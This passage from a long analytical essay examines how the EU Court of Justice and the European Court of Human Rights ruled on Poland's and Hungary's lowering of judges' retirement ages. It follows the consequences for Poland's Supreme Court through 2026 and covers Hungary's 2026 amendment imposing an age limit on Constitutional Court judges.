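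The same provisions reinstated Gersdorf as both a judge and First President. She served her full six-year term until 30 April 2020, as the Network of the Presidents of the Supreme Judicial Courts of the European Union's *Acknowledgement to Mrs. Malgorzata Gersdorf* confirms. But the law also widened the President's power to appoint an acting First President or acting chamber president, which gave him more influence over what would happen when either post became vacant.

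Judges who preferred to stay retired could do so on favourable pension terms. The Commission's count of 22 dates from before the law took effect, so it covers the judges who reported for work in October, some of whom may have taken the pension later. Unlike the lump sum in Hungary, the Polish offer came when the judges were already back at work in their old posts, so a judge who accepted it gave up a position she held.

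The Commission thought the new law seemed to go in the right direction but did not withdraw its action. Poland argued that the case had become pointless, but the Court of Justice still gave judgment in June 2019.

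## Poland: the final judgments on judicial independence

The Court of Justice upheld the Commission's action against Poland on 24 June 2019. The judges had already been back at work for eight months, so the judgment made little difference to them. But it established that cutting judges' careers short can breach EU law because it threatens their independence, a question the Hungarian case had left open. The Court could decide this because of an earlier dispute about pay in Portugal.

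### The Portuguese judges' case

In October 2014 Portugal cut public salaries above €1,500 a month to reduce its budget deficit. The cut began at 3.5% and rose to 10% for anyone earning more than €4,165. A judges' union, the Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses, sued on behalf of the members of the Court of Auditors, arguing that the cut infringed judicial independence. Portugal's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law prohibited the cut.

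It was not obvious that EU law had anything to say about this. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees access to an independent court, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The union also relied on Article 19(1) of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges states to give people effective legal remedies "in the fields covered by Union law". The treaty article does not mention the independence of national courts. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses* (2018), the judges derived it as follows:

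- National courts share the task of applying EU law with the Court of Justice, so each state must ensure that people can enforce their EU rights there (paragraphs 32 to 34).
- A court cannot protect anyone's rights effectively unless it is independent (paragraph 41).
- The state therefore owes this duty for every court that may have to rule on EU law, whether or not the state is implementing EU law at the time (paragraphs 29 and 40).

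The Court of Auditors met this condition because disputes about EU funds and public procurement could come before it. Almost any ordinary court would meet it too, since EU law covers so much of commercial, consumer and employment law. Pech (2018), a professor of European law, writes that the Court of Justice requires only a "virtual link" between the national measure and EU law. He considers this ground-breaking but convincing.

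The Portuguese judges nevertheless lost. The Court of Justice agreed that adequate pay protects independence, just as protection against removal does (paragraph 45). But the pay cut was limited and temporary, and it also applied to ministers, members of parliament and the rest of the public sector (paragraphs 47 to 50). Portugal had phased it out during 2016.

The Court had therefore announced a far-reaching duty in a case where no government had to change anything. *Judicial serendipity*, a case note on the judgment, argues that the Court did this deliberately to make clear that states do not have exclusive control over how they organise their courts. The dates are at least consistent with that reading, since the judgment came on 27 February 2018, two months after Poland's president had signed the new Supreme Court law and five weeks before the law took effect.

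Koen Lenaerts, the President of the Court of Justice, presided over both the Portuguese and the Polish cases. In a speech giving his personal views, *In Courts We Trust*, Lenaerts (2026) recalls that the Court used to ask mainly whether national courts could grant the right remedies. He suggests that perhaps everyone had assumed governments would never threaten judicial independence. This helps to explain why the Commission relied on age discrimination in its 2012 case against Hungary.

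### Poland's objections to any ruling

At the hearing in February 2019, Poland argued that the law of 21 November 2018 had left the case without a purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied its usual rule that it considers only the situation at the deadline set in the reasoned opinion, even if a later law retroactively removes every effect of the contested one (paragraphs 30 and 31).

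This rule matters even when a government has already given way. The interim order lasted only as long as the case, so if the Court had closed the case, parliament could have lowered the age again with no order or ruling to prevent it.

Poland, supported by Hungary, also argued that the Court of Justice could not review the law at all (paragraphs 37 to 41). It said that the EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and that these do not include organising national courts. Poland added that Article 19(1) and the Charter apply only to situations that EU law governs. It accepted that the Portuguese pay cut was such a situation, because Portugal adopted it to meet the conditions of an EU financial assistance programme, but argued that the retirement age for Polish judges had no such link to EU law.

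The Court of Justice agreed that member states are responsible for organising their own courts. But they must comply with EU law when they do so, and the EU does not take over that power by requiring this (paragraph 52). Poland could still set a retirement age for its judges, provided that the way it did so left them independent.

The Court answered that the assistance programme in the Portuguese case had played no role in its decision that Article 19(1) applied (paragraph 51). The programme appears in both the Portuguese court's question and the final answer, which makes Poland's reading understandable, but the Court had decided that Article 19(1) applied by asking only whether the Court of Auditors might rule on EU law. Nobody disputed that Poland's Supreme Court might do so (paragraph 56).

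Poland also relied on Protocol 30, an annex to the treaties about how the Charter applies to Poland and the United Kingdom. The Court replied that the protocol does not concern Article 19(1) and does not exempt Poland from the Charter (paragraph 53). The Commission had also explained at the hearing that it was alleging a breach of Article 19(1) and using the Charter only to interpret that article (paragraph 32).

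### When a state may shorten judges' service

The Court of Justice allows exceptions to the irremovability of judges only if they are proportionate and have legitimate and compelling grounds (paragraph 76). The usual exceptions, incapacity and serious breach of duty, concern the individual judge. A lower retirement age applies regardless of the judge's conduct, and Poland maintained that it was not a removal.

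The Court found that the measure would make sitting judges stop work earlier than they otherwise would have, which was enough to raise "reasonable concerns" about irremovability (paragraph 78). Poland therefore had to show that the measure served a legitimate aim, was proportionate, and left no reasonable doubt about the Supreme Court's independence (paragraph 79).

This put the burden of justification on the government. Hungary had objected that the Commission had not proved that the retirements would reduce the Supreme Court's ability to protect people's rights (paragraph 70). Under the Court's approach, the Commission did not need to prove this. Proving it would have been very hard, because it would have meant comparing the Supreme Court's judgments with those it might have given with different members.

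Lenaerts calls this the "test of appearances", a slightly misleading name because the Court considers more than how a law looks to the public. According to Lenaerts, it examines together what the rules provide, why the state adopted them and how officials apply them. A feature that would be harmless alone can count against the state in combination with others.

### Why the Court doubted Poland's aim

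In 2012 the Court of Justice had accepted a uniform retirement age and a better balance of ages as legitimate aims, and it did so again in paragraph 81. But in the Polish case it also asked whether the government was really pursuing them. It had several reasons for doubt:

- Parts of the explanatory memorandum to the draft law suggested an intention to sideline a certain group of judges. The Venice Commission had pointed this out in 2017 (paragraph 82).
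- The law took five years from each judge's service, but let the President give back up to six. This was difficult to reconcile with either aim (paragraph 84).
- The President could keep some of the judges over 65 and not others, which reinforced the impression that the aim was to exclude a group chosen in advance (paragraph 85).
- The reform concerned only one court, immediately affected a large part of its membership, and cut short the First President's constitutional term (paragraph 86).

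The six-year extension is the strongest of these reasons. The number of judges affected is weaker evidence. People usually join a supreme court late in their careers, so almost any sudden five-year cut in the retirement age would remove many of its members, whatever the government intended.

The Court found that the doubts about Poland's stated aims were serious and that Poland's arguments did not dispel them (paragraph 87), but it did not find that Poland had lied. Serious doubt is easier to establish than bad faith, and it is a suitable test for a parliament, whose members may have voted for the same law for different reasons.

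### Why the lower age could not apply to sitting judges

Even if the Court had believed that Poland's aim was to make retirement rules uniform, it would have ruled against the law. Poland had not shown that the law was an appropriate way to do this, because it gave no objective reason why judges had to stop working at the general retirement age when other workers did not (paragraphs 89 and 90).

The law also lacked transitional measures for judges already in office, which the Court's Hungarian judgment had required (paragraph 91). A rule the Court had developed to protect older employees thus became part of the law on judicial independence. Hungary's 2011 law would have raised fewer doubts about its aim than Poland's, because no official could choose which judges stayed in office. But it would still have failed because it too lacked adequate transitional measures.

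Poland also relied on the Portuguese case, in which the Court had allowed a government to worsen judges' conditions of employment. The Court answered that a limited and temporary pay cut is in no way comparable to ending a judge's career early and for good (paragraphs 92 and 93). The Portuguese measure may have survived because judges shared the burden with the whole public sector and eventually had their full salaries restored, whereas the Polish law was permanent and dealt specifically with one court.

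The Court concluded that no legitimate aim justified applying the lower age to sitting judges (paragraph 96). This goes slightly further than its reasons, which amount to serious doubt about the aim and a poor fit between the aim and the law. But Poland failed on both points, and either failure was enough to defeat its justification.

Simonelli (2019), in *Thickening up judicial independence*, notes that the Court had never before declared a national provision incompatible with Article 19. The result did not surprise him, because the interim order of October 2018 had largely anticipated it.

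### Why the President's discretion was a separate breach

The Commission's second complaint concerned the President's discretion to let judges stay past the retirement age. The Court of Justice treated it separately because such discretion can threaten independence even if the retirement age itself is lawful. A judge who joined the Supreme Court in 2019 could hardly object to retiring at 65, since she had accepted the post on that basis. But if the President could decide whether she stayed until 71, she would be under the same pressure as colleagues who had joined under the old rules.

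Poland had based the President's power to extend a judge's service on the power to appoint judges. The Court distinguished the two because an extension concerns someone who is already a judge (paragraph 109). Unlike a candidate for appointment, a judge who applies for an extension is hearing cases while the President considers her application.

The Court accepted in principle that judges' terms could be extended and that a president could decide on extensions (paragraphs 110 and 111). But it required conditions and procedures that protect judges from any temptation to give in to outside pressure, whether from instructions or indirect influence (paragraph 112). The Polish rules failed because they gave the President no objective criteria, did not require him to give reasons, and did not provide for judicial review (paragraph 114).

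Suppose a 64-year-old judge wants to work for another six years and is hearing a case in which the President has a known interest. Nobody has contacted her, and the President may never have thought about the case. But no criteria limit his decision on her application to stay, so she cannot rule out that her judgment will affect it. If she rules against his interest and he later refuses her application, she will not know why, and no court can find out. If she rules in his favour and he grants it, the losing party has reason to suspect a connection that she cannot disprove.

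How President Duda had used the power therefore did not matter. Even if he followed the council's opinions in September 2018, a future president could have acted differently under the same rules, and a judge deciding a case years before she applied could not know who that president would be.

The uncertainty could also last a long time. A judge whose application was still pending on her 65th birthday stayed in office until the procedure ended. The Commission pointed out that, for judges who reached 65 after 3 July 2018, the law set no deadline for the President to request the council's opinion (paragraph 101). He could therefore leave a judge in office without a decision for as long as he liked. Poland said it was clear that he would ask at once (paragraph 104), but a judge could not have forced him to.

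The council's involvement did not fix these defects. The Court accepted that an advisory body can make such decisions more objective, but only if the body is itself independent and gives properly reasoned opinions based on objective and relevant criteria (paragraphs 115 and 116). The council's largely unreasoned opinions could not give the President objective information (paragraph 117). The Court could therefore avoid the more contentious question of whether the council was independent when parliament had chosen its judicial members.

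Poland compared its system with that of the Court of Justice itself, whose judges serve six-year terms and depend on their own governments for reappointment (paragraph 107). The Court replied that its members, unlike national judges, are appointed for a fixed term and not until retirement. Reappointment also requires the agreement of all member states, after they consult an expert panel (paragraph 121).

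This is probably the least satisfying part of the judgment. A judge in Luxembourg who hopes for a second term has some reason not to annoy her government, and because the other governments must also agree, she has more people to please. The panel and the requirement of common agreement make it harder for a government to reward a favourite, but they do less to protect a judge whom her own government will not nominate again. The Court's stronger answer was that the treaties' rules on its own members cannot reduce what Article 19(1) requires of the states (paragraph 122). That answer settles the legal point but does not show that renewable terms are harmless.

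### The ordinary courts

On 5 November 2019 the Court of Justice ruled on Poland's earlier law of July 2017, which had lowered the retirement age of ordinary court judges from 67 to 60 for women and 65 for men. The journal eucrim, which covers European criminal law, reports that the case, C-192/18, also concerned public prosecutors and the early retirement age of Supreme Court judges.

The different retirement ages for male and female judges breached EU law on equal pay. Kirst, of Dublin City University, explains that the Court treated judges' pensions as pay under Article 157 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. The Court also found a breach of Directive 2006/54, which prohibits different retirement ages for men and women in occupational pension schemes.

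Poland defended the lower retirement age for women as positive discrimination. States may compensate for disadvantages in women's careers, but according to the Court's press release, reproduced by EUbusiness, the lower age did nothing to help women during their working lives. It could even make matters worse, because a judge whose career had progressed slowly while she raised children would lose seven years in which she might have reached a senior post.

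The other breach concerned the Justice Minister's power to let judges stay beyond the new retirement age. The Court relied on its June judgment on Poland's Supreme Court. OKO.press' *EU Court of Justice yet again slams judicial reforms* describes the minister's authority as essentially arbitrary and notes that the minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, was also Prosecutor General. Judges who hoped to continue therefore depended on the head of the service that prosecuted the criminal cases before them, which made this power more troubling in that respect than the President's.

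The Court's November finding was narrower than its June one. According to Agence Europe's *Polish law lowering retirement age of judges infringes EU law, Court confirms*, Poland breached EU law by lowering the retirement age while giving the minister power to extend judges' service. In the June case on the Supreme Court, applying the lower age to sitting judges was a breach in itself. The November ruling concerned the two measures in combination, so it does not establish that a lower age for ordinary judges would have breached Article 19(1) if nobody could grant exceptions.

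Poland had already made the retirement age the same for both sexes and transferred the minister's power to the National Council of the Judiciary, according to Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms. The foreign ministry responded that the judgment applied only to "a historical state of play", as reported in Notes from Poland's *Polish judicial reform contrary to EU law, finds top European court* (2019). However, Courthouse News reports that Poland never reinstated the judges who had already left, though this is a single press account and gives no numbers.

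### Pająk and Others v. Poland

Four female judges complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the same reform after the authorities refused their requests to keep working past the lowered retirement age. In *Pająk and Others v. Poland*, decided on 24 October 2023, the court found two violations of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Poland had violated Article 6 because the judges could not challenge in court the decisions that ended their careers. Refusals by the council were as unreviewable as refusals by the minister, so transferring the power from the minister to the council had not solved the problem. Poland had also discriminated against the judges as women, in breach of Article 14 read together with the right to respect for private life. In 2018 the same court had held that this right did not apply to the 29 Hungarian judges whose complaints it examined in full.

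The Strasbourg ruling complements those from Luxembourg by treating access to a court as a right that the judge herself could claim. The Court of Justice had required a way to challenge refusals because people need to be able to trust the judge who hears their case. The Strasbourg ruling came about six years after the reform, too late to keep anyone at work.

### A test for changes to the retirement age

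These rulings suggest five questions to ask about any law that lowers judges' retirement age. The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs of the June 2019 judgment.

| Question | What the state needs | Hungary, 2011 law | Polish Supreme Court, 2017 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | A justification if the law covers sitting judges (78, 79) | Sitting judges in all courts | Sitting judges, including the First President |
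| What aim has the state proved? | A legitimate aim that is consistent with the rest of the law (81 to 90) | Two legitimate aims, but a law that did not suit them | The same two aims, both in serious doubt |
| How long is the transition? | Enough time to protect judges' legitimate expectations (91) | Six months to a year | Three months to a year |
| Who grants exceptions? | Nobody, or someone bound by objective criteria (110 to 114) | Nobody | The President, without criteria |
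| Who reviews refusals? | A court, with written reasons before it (114) | No refusals to review | Nobody |

The Court of Justice has not said how long a transition must be. Hungary's replacement law of 2013 gives some indication, because the Commission accepted it. That law also applied to sitting judges, but it lowered the retirement age by five years over a ten-year period and did not let any official choose who stayed. It would probably pass all five questions today, although the Court never ruled on it.

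A long transition makes a hidden aim less likely, since a government that wants to remove particular judges will seldom wait ten years. Discretionary exceptions make one more likely, because they let a government apply a general rule selectively. They are also the easiest defect to avoid. A state that wants experienced judges to stay can give all of them the right to do so, as Poland's 2002 law did for judges in good health.

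None of the five questions deals with who fills the vacated posts. The Commission had complained about both the retirement age and the President's power to enlarge the Supreme Court (paragraph 63), but the Court of Justice did not rely on that power in its reasoning. A government can therefore pass this test and still change a court through appointments.

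## Why the outcomes differed, and what reinstatement did not prevent

The Court of Justice reached its final judgment faster against Hungary than against Poland. But most of the Hungarian judges lost their posts for good, while the Polish judges were back at work after 110 days, so the speed of the final judgment cannot explain the difference.

### The two timelines in days

The table counts time from the first forced retirements, which took effect on 30 June 2012 in Hungary and 4 July 2018 in Poland.

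| Event | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Commission sends the letter of formal notice | 165 days before | 2 days before |
| Commission brings the action | 23 days before | 90 days after |
| National court annuls or suspends the rules | 16 days after | 29 days after |
| First interim order | None | 107 days after |
| First known return to work | 216 days after | 110 days after |
| New law on the retirement age takes effect | 276 days after | 181 days after |
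| Final judgment of the Court of Justice | 129 days after | 355 days after |

The EU court ruled against Hungary 152 days after the Commission sued, and against Poland after 265 days. It issued its first interim order against Poland 17 days after the Commission sued.

The Commission sued Hungary more than three weeks before anyone had to leave. If it had asked for interim measures that day, and the Court had granted them as fast as it later did against Poland, the order would have come on 24 June 2012. That was six days before the first departures, so nobody would have needed reinstating.

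The judgment records only a request for the accelerated procedure, so it does not explain why the Commission did not seek interim measures. Halmai and the other scholars who discussed the case debated the Commission's choice of legal ground, which may be part of the reason. Irreparable damage is hard to show in an age discrimination case, because money can usually make up for lost pay. The Commission could have argued that a court president whose post goes to someone else cannot get it back, but that argument would have suited a case about independence better than one about age. The Commission may also have hoped for a domestic remedy, because more than a hundred judges had already complained to the Constitutional Court.

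### Which explanations fit

The interim order of 19 October 2018 is the best-supported explanation for the Polish judges' return, because earlier efforts had failed. In the preceding weeks, Gersdorf had refused to leave, crowds had cheered her, Supreme Court judges had suspended the law, and the Commission had formally told Poland to comply. President Duda still retired seven more judges and appointed at least 36 new ones. Three days after the order, all 22 retired judges reported for work.

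The same Polish government also lowered the retirement age for ordinary court judges. The Court of Justice ruled against that law too, but it had issued no interim order, and Poland never reinstated the judges who had left, according to a single report by Courthouse News. These judges were less prominent than their Supreme Court colleagues, which may also help explain the different outcome, but the case suggests that a ruling on independence does not by itself return judges to work. Basing the case on independence probably mattered more indirectly, by making it easier to show the irreparable harm that an interim order requires.

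The order also came while the most important posts were still open, though only just. The procedure for choosing a new First President could begin once the court had 80 judges, and Duda's appointments of 10 October brought it to at least 86, even without the 22 retired judges. The order came nine days later, when the process of replacing Gersdorf could already have started. In Hungary, the law that let judges return took effect nine months after the first departures, when other people already held most of the leadership posts.

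The Polish judges who kept claiming their posts could not stop the law, but they made the EU court's order easy to carry out. No Hungarian judge could recall the others, as Gersdorf did in Poland. The dismissed Hungarian judges came from courts all over the country, and an official elected by the governing majority administered those courts.

The judges' rank mattered more than their number, because a court can take on an extra judge but can have only one president. Hungary had a bigger task than Poland, with more than 200 people to reinstate compared with 22, but it mostly failed to restore even its ten county and regional court presidents.

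Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats and could write the retirement age into the constitution, which Law and Justice could not do. The Polish constitution still set Gersdorf's term at six years, giving her an argument that András Baka had lacked in Hungary. This difference does not explain why Hungary's remedy was weaker, because Fidesz could have restored the judges at least as easily as Poland did, where the lower chamber passed the necessary law in one day.

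The effect of the threat of penalties is harder to assess. By 2018, unlike in 2012, the Court of Justice had claimed the power to impose daily payments on a state that disobeyed an interim order, but the Commission did not request any in the case about the judges. Members of Poland's governing party introduced the law reversing the retirements 33 days after the Court's interim order. They might have done so to avoid a fine or simply to end the dispute.

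Protest had more visible results a year earlier. In July 2017, after mass demonstrations, Duda vetoed a bill that would have retired every Supreme Court judge except those the justice minister chose to keep. But he signed the lower retirement age into law that December, and protests in July 2018 did not prevent the retirements.

Comparing Hungary and Poland cannot show which difference caused the different outcomes, because the countries differed in all these respects at once and the Court of Justice had developed its case law for six years between the two cases. The order of events within Poland is better evidence. It suggests that the interim order returned the judges to their posts, and that it worked so quickly because the posts were open and the judges were ready to resume them. It does not show that Hungary would have obeyed a similar order.

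### The Supreme Court after 2018

Reinstatement gave the Polish judges back only the years they had lost. All 27 judges the law affected were 65 by July 2018, so all had turned 70 by July 2023.

The interim order also left in place the 37 judges whom Duda had appointed by the end of October 2018. The National Council of the Judiciary had nominated them, and parliament now chose the council's judicial members. Poles commonly call judges nominated by the reshaped council "new" judges, or "neo-judges" if they dispute the appointments, and call the others "old" judges.

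| Date | Old judges | New judges | New judges' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 72 | 0 | 0% |
| November 2018 | 74 | 37 | 33% |
| January 2020 | 64 | 37 | 37% |
| February 2026 | 35 | 56 | 62% |

The November 2018 row is based on the assumption that nobody else had left, and it includes two judges whom the council had proposed before parliament changed the council. The 2020 figures come from Domagalski's newspaper column *Uchwała SN pozwoli wdrożyć ponad 80 nieopublikowanych wyroków TK*. They cover the judges who took part in one ruling and those excluded from it, so they are only a rough guide to the whole court. The 2026 figures are from Polityka's *Wybory w Sądzie Najwyższym. Falstart kontrolowany*.

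On these figures, the number of old judges fell by 29 between 2020 and 2026, while the number of new judges rose by only 19. If there had still been 64 old judges, they would have remained the majority. Piotr Prusinowski, an old judge, told Rzeczpospolita (*Sędziowie emeryci nie zmienią układu sił w SN. Chętnych do powrotu brakuje*, 2026) that most colleagues who left had reached the maximum age and that most of the others had left for health reasons. The majority therefore changed largely through ordinary retirement, and the reshaped council proposed the successors.

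The leadership changed sooner, after Gersdorf's term ended on 30 April 2020. Duda appointed two acting heads in quick succession, then made Małgorzata Manowska, a new judge, First President that May. The court's general assembly selects five candidates, and the President chooses the First President from among them. Old judges say that in 2020 the assembly never got to vote on a resolution presenting the five names, and that its chairman sent Duda the list without its consent.

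When Manowska's term was ending, 29 of the 35 old judges signed a statement refusing to take part in choosing her successor. Their boycott could only delay the choice. The first meeting, on 24 February 2026, needed a quorum of 84 judges, but 48 came. At the second, 51 came, and the quorum was 75 according to Radio Zachód's *Kandydaci na prezesa Sądu Najwyższego znów nie wybrani. W SN bez kworum*, or 76 according to Polityka. The third needed only 32, so the 56 new judges could meet the quorum without the old ones. Polityka argues that Law and Justice designed these rules when old judges were the large majority, to stop them from blocking the process.

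TVN24's *"Zbyszku, mam dla ciebie trzy rady". Manowska odchodzi* reports that all five candidates were new judges. President Karol Nawrocki, Duda's successor, picked Zbigniew Kapiński, who took office on 27 May 2026. He had received 18 votes, more than any other candidate but equal to only a fifth of the court's 91 judges.

Nawrocki's spokesman explained the choice partly by Kapiński's record as a judge. He praised Kapiński as the first to oppose what he called the current government's violations of the rule of law, and mentioned particular decisions, according to wPolityce's *Prezydent Nawrocki mianował Pierwszego Prezesa Sądu Najwyższego* (2026). Judges could conclude that the President rewards rulings he likes, which is close to the problem that secure tenure is meant to prevent. But Kapiński was not simply Law and Justice's candidate. The party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, had publicly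 signalled his opposition to him, and Kapiński says he has never been linked to any political side.

### The dispute in late 2026

Donald Tusk's government, which took office in December 2023, wants to undo the contested appointments but needs the President's signature. On 22 October 2026 the lower chamber passed a bill, which the President vetoed, that would have cancelled the council's nominations from 2018 to May 2026. According to TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową. Waldemar Żurek*, the posts would have become vacant and the state would have held new competitions for them. Judges who had moved up from another court would have returned to it, but could have kept working in their current court on secondment until the competitions took place.

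Nawrocki vetoed the law on 30 November. He argued that the constitution protects judges from removal and that parliament cannot use an ordinary statute to undermine appointments collectively. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, replied that the new judges on the Supreme Court do not form a court and that the state has to pay compensation for their work. Interia's *Prezydent zawetował ustawę praworządnościową, Żurek komentuje. "Pan Nawrocki śmieje się z Polaków"* also quotes him saying that the European Court of Human Rights had resumed work in November on more than 1,600 cases about the judicial changes.

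They disagree about whether the new judges ever acquired tenure. If the judges did, the vetoed law resembled the lower retirement age of 2017, because it would have removed sitting judges as a group without examining anyone's conduct. If a politically chosen council could not make valid appointments, the judges had no tenure to protect. European courts have found fault with the appointment procedure, which supports the government's premise, but their rulings do not settle what should happen to people who have decided cases for up to eight years.

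The Supreme Court's judges have also ruled on one another's status. In January 2020 the old judges of three chambers held that a court is improperly composed if it includes someone the reshaped council selected. In October 2026 Kapiński asked the full court whether anyone may question the President's appointment of a judge, and whether a judge who does so can face disciplinary or criminal liability. Rzeczpospolita's *"Hucpa i czeski film" w Sądzie Najwyższym* (2026) reports that a panel of three then excluded 35 judges from the case. According to Łukaszewicz, in *Przyszedł czas na Sąd Najwyższy*, 31 of them were old judges and four were new.

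Each group thus excluded most of its opponents, but the two exclusions were not equivalent. In 2020 the judges whose appointments were in question had to stand aside. In 2026 such judges were to decide the case, while most of those excluded had secure appointments. Michał Laskowski, one of the excluded judges, suspected the real concern was that old judges could block a resolution by staying away. A resolution of the full court requires at least half the judges of each chamber, and old judges were still the majority in the criminal chamber.

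On the day of the veto, OKO.press' *Nawrocki chroni neo-sędziów i domyka kontrolę nad SN* (2026) claimed that Nawrocki had completed his control over the Supreme Court. The claim is accurate about the court's leadership. Ten days earlier, he had appointed Igor Zgoliński, a new judge, to head the criminal chamber, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent powołał sędziego Igora Zgolińskiego na prezesa Izby Karnej Sądu Najwyższego* (2026). But the claim overstates his control of the judges, since the old judges still hear cases and reject much of what their new colleagues decide.

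The new majority also cannot rely on others to follow its rulings. On 18 November three chambers, with a large majority of new judges, held that only people who had taken their oath in the President's presence could issue judgments of the Constitutional Tribunal. According to TVN24's *Uchwała trzech izb Sądu Najwyższego w sprawie orzeczeń Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*, a deputy justice minister responded that a gathering of people not entitled to sit on the Supreme Court did not change the law. Lower courts sent the Supreme Court almost 57% fewer legal questions than a decade earlier. Rzeczpospolita's *Sąd Najwyższy traci autorytet. Zaskakujące dane nie pozostawiają złudzeń* (2026) attributes the fall to the dispute and the loss of trust it has caused.

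### What the delay achieved

Reinstatement may only have postponed the capture of the court. New judges now hold the majority and the main leadership posts, and the earlier return of 22 judges no longer affects the balance between the two groups. In November 2026 parliament was considering a bill to let retired judges under 70 come back. Dariusz Zawistowski, a Supreme Court judge who heads the National Council of the Judiciary, told Rzeczpospolita that very few would, because too much time had passed.

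Still, reinstatement substantially delayed the new judges' majority. By the end of August 2018, Duda had advertised enough vacancies to give them that majority within months if the 22 judges had not returned. With the 22 back, the old judges still clearly outnumbered the new ones in January 2020.

They used that time to challenge the new appointments. The First President can refer a question about judges' status to the court, as Kapiński did in 2026, and Gersdorf still held that office in January 2020. A successor chosen by Duda would have had little reason to seek such a ruling. Opponents of the new judges still rely on the 2020 resolution, and the law that Nawrocki vetoed reflected the same view of their appointments. The resolution also helped create the present confusion, because it gave lawyers a reason to contest judgments but did not remove the people who issued them.

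The precedent affected later cases. After the June 2019 judgment, the Court of Justice found that the Supreme Court's new disciplinary chamber was not independent enough either, and Poland replaced it in 2022. *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists* (Harper, 2026) points out that the successor chamber is also contested, because many of its judges were appointed through the same council. In December 2025 the Court of Justice also ruled that breaking national law when choosing the Constitutional Tribunal's president undermines that tribunal's independence.

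The delay and the precedent therefore probably mattered, but neither protected the court for long without a change in who nominated its judges. Law and Justice lost power in December 2023, five months after the last of the 27 judges had turned 70. The contested council kept working until May 2026, when parliament chose new judicial members after judges around the country gave their opinions on the candidates.

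## Hungary in 2026: an age limit used against the previous government's appointees

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian election of April 2026, ending sixteen years of Fidesz government. Unlike Donald Tusk's government in Poland, it could therefore amend the constitution and remove its predecessor's appointees even if the President objected. In July, parliament adopted the 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law, which restored a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, including those already in office. Four of the fifteen judges had to leave, among them the court's president, Péter Polt. The government's supporters saw this as repairing a court that Fidesz had filled with its own nominees, while critics saw it as the same method Fidesz had used on the ordinary courts in 2011.

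### The old age limit and its return

The age limit goes back to the political compromise that ended communist rule. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), constitutional judges used to leave office at 70 and elect their own president, and both rules protected their independence. An age limit makes it harder for a government to entrench the judges it has chosen. A judge who leaves at 70 is also unlikely to favour the government in the hope of another senior post.

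The committee writes that both rules applied until 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) instead says that the age limit was abolished in 2013, to keep five judges whom Fidesz preferred. The later date is more likely for the age limit, because the committee gives one date for both rules, and 2012, when the Fundamental Law took effect, probably refers to the election of the president.

Fidesz lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges but let constitutional judges serve out their terms regardless of age.

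Magyar's government published its draft amendment on 22 June 2026 and gave the public five days to comment, although the Helsinki Committee argues that Hungarian law requires at least eight. Parliament adopted the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, according to Origo's *A Fidesz a strasbourgi Emberi Jogi Bírósághoz fordult a parlamenti képviselők mandátumának* (2026).

The bill at first applied the age limit only to sitting judges who had already turned 70. Domány (2026), in *Nem csak négyen kényszerülnek távozni az Alkotmánybíróságból*, reports that five days before the vote, unnamed members of the governing party proposed extending it to sitting judges who turned 70 later. This affected Csaba Hende, who would lose seven years of his term, and Zoltán Márki, who would lose three; both will turn 70 in 2030. The change made the rule more general, but the original version suggests that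 the government mainly had in mind the four judges it could remove at once.

Those four left on 1 September, according to *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026), by Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, three lawyers on the Helsinki Committee's staff. Origo's *Reformtervek, átalakulás és a Sólyom László által megteremtett joggyakorlat* (2026) gives the same date, but it also quotes a clause that ended their terms on the first day of the month after the amendment took effect. That would have been 1 August, because the amendment was in force by 19 July, yet Polt was still deciding cases in mid-August. The quoted clause matches the June draft, so parliament probably added a month before the final vote.

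### Who left and who replaced them

Polt (70) had been Prosecutor General under Fidesz and became president of the Constitutional Court shortly before his 70th birthday. The others were Mária Haszonicsné Ádám (71), who had run the office of the President of the Republic; Zoltán Lomnici (72), a former president of the Supreme Court; and Miklós Juhász (74), a former head of the competition authority.

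Hende left even earlier, in July, for a reason unrelated to his age. The amendment bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, and Hende had been a member from 2002 until he joined the court in 2025. Windisch (2026) explains that an older provision in the statute on the Constitutional Court ends the membership of any judge who can no longer stand for parliament. Sitting members of parliament can stay until the next election, but Hende lost his post at once. Journalists had reported in June that he would stay, and Domány still expected him to serve until 2030, so either the government had not noticed how the two rules would interact or it had not told anyone.

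Parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a constitutional and international lawyer, to Hende's seat on 27 July. It elected five more judges on 15 September, each by 137 votes to 6, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026), a news agency report. Four of them replaced the judges who had passed the age limit, and the fifth replaced Ágnes Czine, whose twelve-year term was ending in November anyway. The amendment also shortened the terms of new judges to nine years, the length that had applied until 2011.

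Tisza nominated all five. Fidesz and its Christian Democrat partners called the process illegitimate and walked out before the vote. Mi Hazánk, a smaller opposition party, put forward five candidates of its own, but parliament's justice committee supported none.

Tisza filled six of the court's fifteen seats in 2026. Without the amendment, the party could have filled only Czine's. The nine remaining judges all joined under Fidesz and still form a majority, so the age limit did not give the new government control of the court. But it removed the court's president, and the amendment returned the choice of his successor to the judges.

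The government has since proposed weakening another of the court's protections. By law, parliament cannot give the Constitutional Court a smaller budget than in the previous year. Infostart's *Fontos védőhálót veszíthet el az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in November would abolish this minimum. Separate rules set judges' salaries, so those would stay the same, but a budget cut would leave the court less money for everything else.

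The amendment's preamble describes it as rules for the period until Hungary adopts a new constitution. In December 2026 the government was only about to publish a bill on how the drafting would work, according to Origo's *Magyar Péter több fontos bejelentést tett a kormányülés előtt* (2026). The six new judges' terms run until 2035, so the effects of the age limit could last long after the transition.

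### Can removal be justified?

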